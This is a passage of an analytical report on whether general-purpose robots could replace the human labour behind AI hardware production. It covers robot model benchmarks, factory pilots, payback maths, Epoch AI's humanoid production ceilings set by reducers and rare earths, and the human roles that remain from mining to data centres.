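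Later results are better but still far from what a factory needs. π0.7 folded T-shirts on a type of robot that had never folded laundry in training, and did about as well as expert human operators controlling that robot for the first time. LiberAI tested its Liber-0 model ten times on each of 60 tasks, without any robot demonstrations of them. The model succeeded in 63.5% of attempts at picking things up and putting them down, 34% at other handling tasks, and 10.5% at the hardest group, which included tasks with many steps.

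General-purpose AI models have also become good at controlling robots. Nvidia tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on 120 simulated tasks. The model had no special training on robot data, but it succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for the best specialised model on the test's leaderboard (unwire.hk, *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%*, 2026). OpenAI has since merged its robotics researchers into its main research group.

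Progress has sped up sharply. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks in five sets of tests that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Three months is a short period, but these gains came from better AI rather than better robots, as Cotra's view predicts.

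However, these models are slow and expensive to run. In Nvidia's test, Astra cost about $36 in computing for each success. A cheaper method cost about $2 and succeeded 66% of the time, but took more than 18 seconds for each decision, while specialised models decide in milliseconds. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* adds that Astra is too large to run on a robot, so the robot would probably need a smaller onboard model in case its connection failed.

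Some of the slowness comes from the code between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the same arms and AI model, better control code raised successes from five out of ten to ten out of ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still very slow for this task.

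### Long tasks and mistakes

Small error rates add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job only 61% of the time. If it notices and repairs half its errors, the figure rises to 78%.

*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (May 2026) tested a planner that checks whether each step worked and tries again if it didn't. Across three tasks on a real robot arm, success rose from 10 out of 60 attempts to 35 with the planner. On the longest task it rose from 5 out of 20 to 9, which could easily be chance.

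Small differences between rival robot models' test results mean very little. Arkhangelskiy found that researchers typically run 10 to 20 trials of each task, but reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 600 or more. Results also depend on the test setup. Swapping the positions of the camera and a bin changed one model's completion rate by 22 points.

Memory is another limit. Rebuilding an engine takes hours, but Physical Intelligence's models could remember about 15 minutes of their own actions, according to Understanding AI.

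### Hands and touch

Brooks argues that robots won't become dexterous without much better touch data. Robots have done some delicate jobs with little sense of touch, but slowly and in narrow conditions. Rivière and Denain describe a system that plugged in four types of rigid connector without failing, taking 27 seconds each. A robot from the Chinese company ByteDance threaded shoelaces with 83% success, about five times slower than a person. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door with a key, also about five times slower than a person, though apparently only with locks it had trained on. It succeeded 52% of the time across a set of household challenges that included the key.

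The most impressive industrial result comes from the battery maker CATL, which uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which twist and sag. CATL claims the robots are 99% reliable and work at human speed. If that is accurate, robot hands are already good enough for at least one awkward assembly job, although the robots handle the same connectors every time.

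General-purpose models are much worse at using a robot's hands than at making it walk. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had nine of them control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. All nine crossed a room full of packages without moving any. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks. Laurente-Ticong notes that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

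This doesn't show whether the hands or the software caused the failures, because nobody tried the same tasks by teleoperation. That would be a useful experiment, especially with real hands.

### Paid work, pilots and demonstrations

Most of the robots with the best record of paid work aren't humanoids. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows and picks many kinds of goods at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to move it into position. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots work more than 99% of the time. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed inspection.

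Humanoid robots have much less of a track record in factories. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure 02 spent 11 months loading sheet metal parts for welding. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that it loaded 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, which is one part every 50 seconds but only about 26 hours of work a week. Tomorrow's World Today's *Why Humanoid Robots are Moving From Trade Shows to Assembly Lines* gives a success rate of 99%. If that means 99% of parts, the robot failed about once every 83 minutes of work. It did only this task, in a space prepared for it, while the people nearby switched between jobs and handled the exceptions.

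In China, ZhaoFeng Mechanical uses 15 Kuavo humanoids to load parts for wheel bearings. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, they handled more than 60,000 parts in a year with over 98% success, after about 15,000 practice grasps. Each part takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. At the worker's pace, one person could load 60,000 parts, roughly what the 15 robots handled in a year, in 250 hours, or just over six working weeks.

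These robots are useful because they can switch between more than ten types of part, which fixed arms can't easily do. But City News Service reports that nobody expects humanoids to do wiring, welding or painting in car factories for at least eight years. That may be too pessimistic for some wiring jobs, given CATL's connector work.

In Siemens' much shorter trial in Germany, a robot from the British company Humanoid moved about 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours and completed over 90% of its tasks, according to Banker.bg's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026).

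Figure's most striking result comes from a demonstration on its own premises in May 2026, when three Figure 03 robots running its Helix-02 model sorted 249,560 packages in 200 hours without teleoperation. Money.bg's *Роботи вършат човешка работа над седмица без спиране* reports that in a separate ten-hour contest, a robot sorted 12,732 packages and a human intern 12,924. Rivière and Denain had judged Figure's earlier package-sorting robot to be about four times slower than an average worker. The contest result is a large improvement on that, even allowing for a favourable choice of task and opponent.

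Companies rarely publish how often people step in to help their robots. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model in a laundry worked autonomously 92% of the time. At that rate, one person could in principle look after about 12 such robots, if no two needed help at the same time.

Customers are now placing larger orders. Humanoid plans to put 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the German supplier Schaeffler's factories by 2032, starting with two sites between December 2026 and June 2027, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026). Schaeffler also makes the powered joints in Humanoid's robots, so some of the robots could help make robot parts. In a smaller example from Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a two-armed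 robot smooths the edges of spacers that go into robots of its own kind, though this is only one step in assembling one machine and is far from self-sustaining production.

Investors are still funding much of this work. Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue yet, was seeking at least $1 billion at a $20 billion valuation (Dina, 2026). Centrum.cz found that no one had publicly documented a humanoid paying for itself on a factory line.

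### Batteries, breakdowns and payback

A Figure 03 runs for about four hours on a charge. Figure kept a robot working at its conveyor by rotating three of them, swapping in a fresh one whenever a battery ran low. Together they sorted packages at roughly the rate of one robot, so each probably worked about a third of the time. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots run for two hours on a charge and wheeled ones for 10 to 20, which favours wheels wherever the floor is flat.

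Figure reported no hardware failures in its 200 hours, but that run was too short to show much. If only one robot worked at a time and breakdowns came at random, a fleet that broke down every 67 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of running 200 hours without a failure. BMW's 1,250 hours are better evidence of endurance, though Brooks's Sawyer arm lasted 28 times as long. ZhaoFeng's robots have reportedly met the required time between failures, but the report gives no number.

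Some faults appear only with age. Older humanoids from Agility Robotics sometimes shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. There are few public figures on how quickly robot hands wear out, which matters because even a good hand might be no use to a factory if it needs replacing every month.

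Speed and lifespan together decide whether a robot is worth buying. Money.bg gives a price of $50,000 to $80,000 for a humanoid and says it pays for itself in a US warehouse in 12 to 18 months. The payback period in years is

*P* / (*h* × *s* × *w* − *m*)

where *P* is the price, *h* the hours the robot works each year, *s* its speed relative to a person, *w* the hourly cost of a worker and *m* the yearly cost of repairs, power and supervision. Suppose the robot costs $65,000, works 4,000 hours a year, replaces labour at $20 an hour and costs $20,000 a year to run. At full human speed it saves $60,000 a year and pays for itself in 13 months. At half speed it saves only $20,000, and payback takes 39 months.

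If the robot also needs replacing after a year, it never pays for itself, because the owner spends $65,000 on a new robot every year to save $20,000. The table gives the cost of having the robot do as much work as a person does in an hour.

| Robot's lifespan | Full human speed | Half human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | $8.25 | $16.50 |
| One year | $21.25 | $42.50 |

A robot that lasts only one year costs slightly more than the $20 worker, even if it works as fast as a person. The whole installation can also cost far more than the robot. Centrum.cz cites an estimate of 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna (very roughly $100,000 to $230,000) for a humanoid system. The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT has proposed a less misleading measure of output than the number of robots shipped. This measure multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative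 to a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*.

For AI production to sustain itself, each robot would have to do more work in its lifetime than it takes to build and maintain one, though robots wouldn't have to be cheaper than people. In the worst case above, a robot does the equivalent of 2,000 hours of human work before it wears out. If building and maintaining it took more than that, including all the work along its supply chain, robots couldn't replace themselves as they wore out.

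### Results to watch for

The case for Cotra's view would be much stronger if humanoids that companies already own became much more useful through software updates alone. Arkhangelskiy plans to extend his tests to inserting parts and assembling small objects. If AI models came close to a human operator's speed on those tasks when using the same arm, software would no longer be the main obstacle to automating them. A rise in Liber-0's score on its hardest tasks from 10.5% to 80 or 90% on real robots, still without demonstrations of those tasks, would be strong evidence that robots can do the many less common jobs in the AI hardware chain.

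Lee's view would be stronger if skilled operators controlling the best robot hands couldn't do ordinary assembly work, even with good touch feedback. It would also be stronger if robots became clever but kept breaking, or if factories still needed about as many people on site to help the robots.

Orders from customers should be more informative than demonstrations. Renault wants to go from ten humanoids at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later, and Hyundai plans to start using Boston Dynamics' Atlas in 2028. If those companies and Schaeffler buy more robots once they know what repairs cost, and give them new tasks without months of retraining, Cotra's ten-year forecast will look considerably more plausible. Lee's forecast will look considerably more plausible if the robots are still moving the same boxes in 2029.

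## How fast robots and their parts could be produced

Software that made robots good at factory work could spread within days, but building enough robots to run it would take years. In April 2026 Epoch AI tried to estimate how many years by looking at current output, past surges in demand for other machines, and the factories and parts robot makers would need.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's figures for 2025 show how much the types of robot differ.

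| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, makers would build about 75 million in 2031. Epoch AI has little confidence in that number, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and demand from researchers and marketing departments could run out long before then. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, because buyers use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have also cut prices for these robots to more than 90% below Boston Dynamics's, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

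So far, humanoid production has barely slowed. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, and IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports another 16,000 in the third quarter. Counterpoint expects just over 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 figure, or a doubling roughly every seven months. Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000.

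But the highest count is about twice the lowest. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a rival estimate of 19,100 for the first half of 2026. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 from China alone but didn't disclose how it counted. Even a single company can have several totals. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

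Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research and data collection. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, so only about 4,000 new humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as parks and shops. AGIBOT, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.

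Factory orders are growing, though. UBTECH raised its 2026 target for factory humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Humanoids are still expensive. In 2025, UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size ones for about 820 million yuan, or roughly $110,000 each with services included.

Demand for ordinary robots could also jump. Toyota estimates that it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, mostly conventional industrial machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). That equals more than eight months of the world's output of robot arms. Toyota hasn't approved a budget for them.

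### What happened in past surges

Robots that could do most manual work would cause a far larger surge in demand. Epoch AI compared this with surges in wartime, when governments suddenly wanted as many tanks or shells as factories could make. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand surged.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
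| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 |

In the cases that Epoch AI considers most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. That range excludes rubber, where the factor rose more than fourfold, and drones, where it rose by a fifth.

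Output of four-legged robots grows about 2.3-fold a year. If wartime growth were 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast, output would grow 3.2- to 5.1-fold a year and double every five to seven months (Epoch AI gives five to eight). Output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months. For humanoids, Epoch AI supposes that production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and that wartime growth starts then. After three years, output would be between 10 and 30 million a year.

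Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, but robot companies have no such power. However, the profits from replacing human labour might attract more money than any of these wars did. The comparison shows that production of complicated machines can grow very fast, but it does not show which part of a robot would run short.

### Building the factories

A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine if cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant there takes about six to ten months. Until new plants open, robot production can't grow much faster than it already does, so a company that saw demand jump at the end of 2027 would spend much of 2028 on construction.

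Epoch AI estimates how much factory space robots need from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot US plant where Agility Robotics hopes to build 10,000 humanoids a year. If the plant reaches 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that car plants make. At that rate, building ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which Epoch AI equates to 20 Tesla-sized factories. RoboFab currently builds only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the similarity to car plants supports the estimate better than RoboFab's target does.

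Epoch AI estimates that those factories would need about 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate for running them may be much too low, because RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at that ratio the factories would need nearly 800,000. Even then, each worker would make about a dozen robots a year, so a shortage of assembly workers probably wouldn't hold production back for long.

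### The parts that would run out first

Epoch AI listed the parts in a typical humanoid, estimated how many of each the world makes in a year, and divided:

ceiling = yearly supply of the part / number of that part in each robot

The part in shortest supply limits how many robots can be made. That part is the reducer, a precision gearbox that lowers a motor's speed to increase its turning force. Factories already make 7 billion cameras a year, so cameras won't be the limit, and batteries, bearings and wiring aren't close to being the limit either.

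| Type of reducer | Made each year | Number in each humanoid | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that bear heavy loads | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | about 12 | 1,000,000 |

Each humanoid needs both planetary and cycloidal reducers, and the supply of each type is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, so that is the overall limit. It is about 30 times the number built in 2025 and ten times the number expected for 2026. The limit assumes that humanoid makers buy every reducer in the world. If existing customers, such as makers of factory arms, still bought half of them, the limit would be 250,000.

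The need for spare parts would lower it further. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gearboxes, batteries and sensors in today's humanoids only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness and lifetime. If a million humanoids were at work and each needed a quarter of its reducers replaced every year, repairs would take half the supply of reducers.

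Dexterous hands would make the shortage much worse. Tesla's Optimus has 28 powered joints in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. If each of the 50 needed a strain-wave reducer, a robot would use 62 instead of 12, and the ceiling would fall to about 194,000 robots a year. Epoch AI counts 50 joints in each hand, which would lower the ceiling to 107,000. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing suppliers may not be able to make them on the same machines.

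Companies are only starting to make such hands in quantity. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiLink, an AGIBOT spin-off it calls a market leader, has made just over 15,000 hands, enough for 7,500 two-handed robots. Good hands would matter most for the rare and awkward jobs along the AI hardware chain. Warehouse work and simple assembly may not need them, and better software has often made up for crude grippers.

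Robot makers have ways around the reducer shortage. *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*, by Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that Chinese humanoids often use larger motors with very little gearing, which removes the need for expensive precision reducers. Alden also argues that reducers aren't a bottleneck for Western robot makers.

Reducer makers can expand, too. They work to tolerances of micrometres, about a thousand times looser than those in chip making, and don't need clean rooms. Epoch AI's cautious estimates have output doubling by 2028 and quadrupling by 2030, and it thinks a demand shock could increase output 10- to 30-fold. Quadrupling would provide enough reducers for 2 million humanoids, but other parts would then run short. Today's supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors is enough for 1.25 million robots, and the supply of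 planetary roller screws for 1.5 million.

Roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line. McKinsey considers them a more acute risk than reducers, because few companies make them and robot makers have few substitutes. Humanoid.guide (2026), a trade guide, predicts that grinding their threads will limit production until 2027 or 2028. Suppliers are reluctant to build large plants for these parts while robot makers order so few. Humanoids also have no standard design, so investing in tools for any one version of a part is risky.

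All these ceilings are rough. CSET warns that demand for robot parts is nearly impossible to estimate without a standard parts list. For example, calypsoresearch's *Humanoid Robotics* forecasts that demand for strain-wave reducers will exceed today's capacity in 2028. By Epoch AI's figures, exceeding that capacity would take more than a million humanoids, about twice as many as the market research firm IDC forecasts for 2030 in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

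### Magnets and rare earths

The motors in a humanoid contain 2 to 4.5 kilograms of neodymium magnets, with the most in designs that save on reducers. Alden estimates that these magnets hold 0.57 to 1.3 kilograms of neodymium and praseodymium, the "light" rare earths that make them strong. They also hold 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium, a "heavy" rare earth that helps them work when hot. Robot makers don't publish the grade of magnet they use, and one grade higher or lower could change the dysprosium figure by up to half.

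Ten million humanoids a year would need about a tenth of the light rare earths sold worldwide in 2024 and 12% of the heavy ones. Electric car makers use less light rare earth than that each year, but as much heavy rare earth as 26 million humanoids would need. An electric car uses about half as much magnet material as a humanoid, but its motor runs hotter and needs more dysprosium, a heavy rare earth. Only the most extreme forecasts are out of reach. Elon Musk has predicted 10 billion humanoids by 2040, which would require 186 years of magnet production at the current rate, according to Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets*.

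The supply of rare earths is much less secure outside China, which has about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining, according to McKinsey. Refiners elsewhere produce enough light rare earths for between eight and nine million humanoids a year, if all of it went to humanoids, but almost no heavy rare earths. Brazil's Serra Verde mine is the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia, and the West has little capacity to separate them. Chinese export controls could therefore halt Western robot production long before the world ran short of rare earths.

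Motors with ordinary ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but they are about 30% heavier for the same force. The extra weight is probably acceptable in most joints, though not in fingers. More gearing allows smaller magnets but requires more reducers, which makes the reducer shortage worse.

### How many by the end of 2030

Taking factories and parts together, Epoch AI thinks a demand shock at the end of 2027 could clearly lead to production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. It considers 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time. Making more than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. Its central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million.

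Market forecasters, who don't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do, expect far fewer humanoids. IDC and the firm behind WAM's figures both predict about half a million in 2030. Some magnet traders expect 890,000, according to Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*.

Epoch AI mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots, and doesn't model superintelligent AI managing the expansion. It expects robot labour to speed up production only after the first few waves of robots. That seems right, since assembly needs relatively few people. Robots would save more time by grinding screws or building factories. Better management by AI could help sooner, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. Epoch AI's range is therefore probably too low for a world that already has the kind of AI Cotra expects.

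### Enough robots to replace people?

Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of workers. Suppose the number is 30 million and each robot does one person's work, as it would if it ran 4,000 hours a year at half human speed. If production stays constant, the number of working robots levels off at yearly output multiplied by a robot's lifespan in years.

| Humanoids made each year | Working robots if each lasts one year | Working robots if each lasts five years |
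|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| 3 million | 3 million | 15 million |
| 10 million | 10 million | 50 million |

Only the last combination replaces all 30 million workers. Making robots last five times as long increases the robot workforce as much as building five times as many factories. Humanoids wouldn't have to do all the work, because arms and other machines are easier to make and could do much of it. Smaller labor shortages would be filled quickly. Beard told a congressional committee that the United States had more than 400,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs. At 1.5 to 3 million robots a year, factories would make that many robots in two or three months.

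These numbers are consistent with Cotra's ten-year forecast if adequate robots arrive within about five years. They also differ less than they seem to from Lee's estimate that 10 to 20 years will pass between the first adequate humanoid and 100 million or a billion cheap ones. If output reached 3 to 10 million a year three years after the shock and then doubled annually, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate for early growth, makers would have built 100 million robots after six to eight years and a billion after nine to eleven. Most of the disagreement is therefore about when the first adequate robot will arrive.

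### Forecasts to check

*Questions by exmateriae* collects current estimates for a set of questions that Epoch AI published with the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters give an 80% chance that, before 2031, a state or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing. They expect general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032, and Chinese firms to make 67% of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. Only 11 to 31 people have answered each question, so the estimates deserve little weight yet.

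A larger group of Metaculus forecasters gives a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). That price would require much cheaper parts, since McKinsey estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000.

Parts production should give an earlier signal than sales of finished robots. If reducer output hasn't doubled by 2028, even the low end of Epoch AI's range will look doubtful. If it has, and output of roller screws and sensors has kept pace, it will matter who is buying the robots. Counterpoint expects clearer growth in logistics, consumer electronics and car parts in the first half of 2027. Repeat orders from customers in those industries would be much better evidence of lasting demand than more robots at theme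 parks.

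## How much of AI hardware production still needs people

Cotra and Lee's guess of tens of millions of workers is hard to check because most of them also supply customers outside the AI industry. A miner's copper goes into house wiring as well as data centres, and the fabs that make Nvidia's processors also make phone chips. The kind of work people still do at each step is easier to identify. Machines do most of the processing, and people mainly build, install and repair the machines.

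### From the mine to the wafer

Mining is mostly digging, crushing and moving large amounts of rock, which machines do well. At some large open-pit mines, driverless trucks already haul the rock. People still plan the blasting, repair the trucks and crushers, and decide what to do when the ground differs from the survey.

Silicon refining is more like running a chemical plant. Furnaces turn quartz into crude silicon. Other equipment converts this into a gas, distils it and deposits very pure silicon, called polysilicon, on hot rods. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon and pull a single large crystal from it. Computers control the temperatures and speeds, while workers load, empty, clean and repair the equipment. General-purpose robots could plausibly do much of this work, because the same tasks recur in the same place. Mines are harder to automate because the ground and the mix of machines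 differ from mine to mine.

### Inside a chip plant

Fabs are probably the most automated part of the chain. People rarely touch the wafers. Vehicles hanging from the ceiling carry them between machines in sealed boxes, and robot arms inside each machine pick them up.

The remaining work is to keep a very long process within tight limits. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a leading-edge wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, with many other steps in between. If a tool drifts, somebody has to notice, work out why and correct it. TSMC tells applicants for technician jobs in Arizona that their judgement on shift directly affects how much of each wafer is usable.

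People also install the tools. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, once TSMC's second Arizona fab has its wiring, pipes and ventilation, crews check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before they move the tools in. Another TSMC job advertisement, *Tool Install*, is for managers with experience connecting tools to gas, chemicals and electricity.

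By December 2026 TSMC had more than 3,500 employees in Arizona, with one fab in production and a second being fitted out, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The White House estimates that the wider expansion supports more than 12,000 construction jobs, over three times as many. TSMC expects the first three phases to provide 6,000 direct jobs, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Running existing fabs would therefore take far fewer people than running them while quickly building more.

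Fabs employ few people for what they produce. I-Connect007 reported an earlier plan in which two Arizona fabs would directly employ 4,500 people and make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 133 per employee. Patel estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's latest chips takes about 61,000 wafers of processors and related chips and 170,000 wafers of memory. At that rate, about 460 people could make the processors and related chips in a year. Assuming memory fabs need as much labour per wafer, another 1,300 could make the memory. Fewer than 2,000 fab workers could then supply the chips for a data centre costing about $50 billion.

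That figure leaves out many people. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* gives a company-wide total, which includes staff who develop new processes, package chips or make older types of chip. A company that only copied its existing fabs could do without many of the developers. But automation hasn't stopped TSMC from hiring so far. It planned to add 8,000 people in Taiwan in 2026 (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC to hire 8,000 workers in 2026*).

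### The machines that print the chips

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inside each one, a laser hits falling droplets of tin, which give off ultraviolet light, and mirrors direct the light to the pattern and then onto the wafer. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists more than 44,000 employees, 5,100 suppliers and sales of 535 lithography machines of all kinds. That is about 80 employees for each machine sold, although many of those employees do research or service older machines. By comparison, Agility hopes its humanoid factory will build 20 robots a year for each employee.

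Patel calls the production of EUV mirrors "artisanal". The German company Zeiss makes most of the optics. Each machine contains about 18 mirrors, so 65 machines a year need only about 1,200, too few to easily justify a specialised production line. ASML also assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then reassembles and tests it, which takes many months. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this sort of rare, varied work, but it requires far more precision than any factory job humanoids do now.

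ASML has started cutting staff, though apparently not the people who build and repair machines. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that the cuts came from reorganising ASML's engineers and removing some leadership roles. ASML still expected to grow in manufacturing and customer support.

### Packaging, memory and servers

In packaging, machines place and bond the chips, and people look after the machines, as in chip fabrication, but Patel considers packaging much simpler. Memory fabs work much like TSMC's but print a different design.

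Server assembly involves more manual work. The newest AI servers fill whole racks and are liquid-cooled throughout, and workers have to fit the boards, pipes and cables. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer best known for assembling iPhones, says it builds 40% of the world's AI servers, according to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World's A.I. Servers* (2026).

Foxconn is also testing humanoid robots, with more than ten in its Texas facilities by October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026). That month it introduced two wheeled models, one that lifts things vertically and one that bends at the waist for assembly, loading and unloading. Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston, so this is a small trial.

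Other robots there may matter more. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reported in March that the start-up Skild AI would supply general-purpose software for robots on the Houston lines where Foxconn assembles Nvidia's server racks. The companies called this an early commercial deployment, but they haven't said what share of the work the robots do or how often people step in. If CATL's results with battery connectors hold up, robots may soon be able to do parts of server cabling.

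### Data centres and power

A data centre is faster to build than a fab. Patel says it takes less than a year, and Amazon has done it in eight months. But this is ordinary construction work. Crews lay cable, fit pipes and bolt down racks, and robots do little of it yet. Once a data centre is running, software monitors the servers and adjusts the cooling, and technicians replace whatever fails. Those repairs look comparatively easy to automate, since the operator can standardise the racks and leave room for a robot to move between them.

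Grids are much less suited to robots. A power station needs few people in normal operation because automatic controls match electricity supply to demand from second to second. But the lines, transformers and substations stand outdoors across whole continents, differ in age and design, and can fail in large numbers during a storm. Lee's concern about needing somebody at every remote site applies strongly to grids.

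The table brings the steps together. The headcounts cover whole companies, including work that has nothing to do with AI.

| Step | What machines mostly do | What people mostly do | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, including quartz | Dig, crush and haul | Blasting, repairs, unexpected ground | Not covered here |
| Polysilicon and wafers | Melt, distil, grow crystals and saw | Loading, cleaning, repairs | Not covered here |
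| Lithography machines | Make and measure precise parts | Assembly, testing, installation, service | ASML: over 44,000, plus staff at 5,100 suppliers |
| Chip fabrication | Carry and process wafers | Installing, tuning and repairing tools | TSMC: about 84,000 worldwide |
| Packaging and memory | Stack, bond and test chips | Tuning and repairs | Some packaging staff are in TSMC's total; memory not covered here |
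| Server assembly | Place parts on circuit boards | Fitting racks, pipes and cables | Not covered here |
| Data centres | Monitor servers and control cooling | Construction, replacing parts | Not covered here |
| Power stations and grids | Generate and switch power | Inspection, repairs, storm damage | Not covered here |

Adding these figures up would not give the number of people AI needs. Both companies serve many customers outside AI, and the figures leave out steps such as mining, construction and power, which probably employ far more people than chip making.

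### Can chip makers pass on what they know?

TSMC's move to Arizona is the nearest thing to a real test of Lee's claim that running a fab depends on tacit knowledge.

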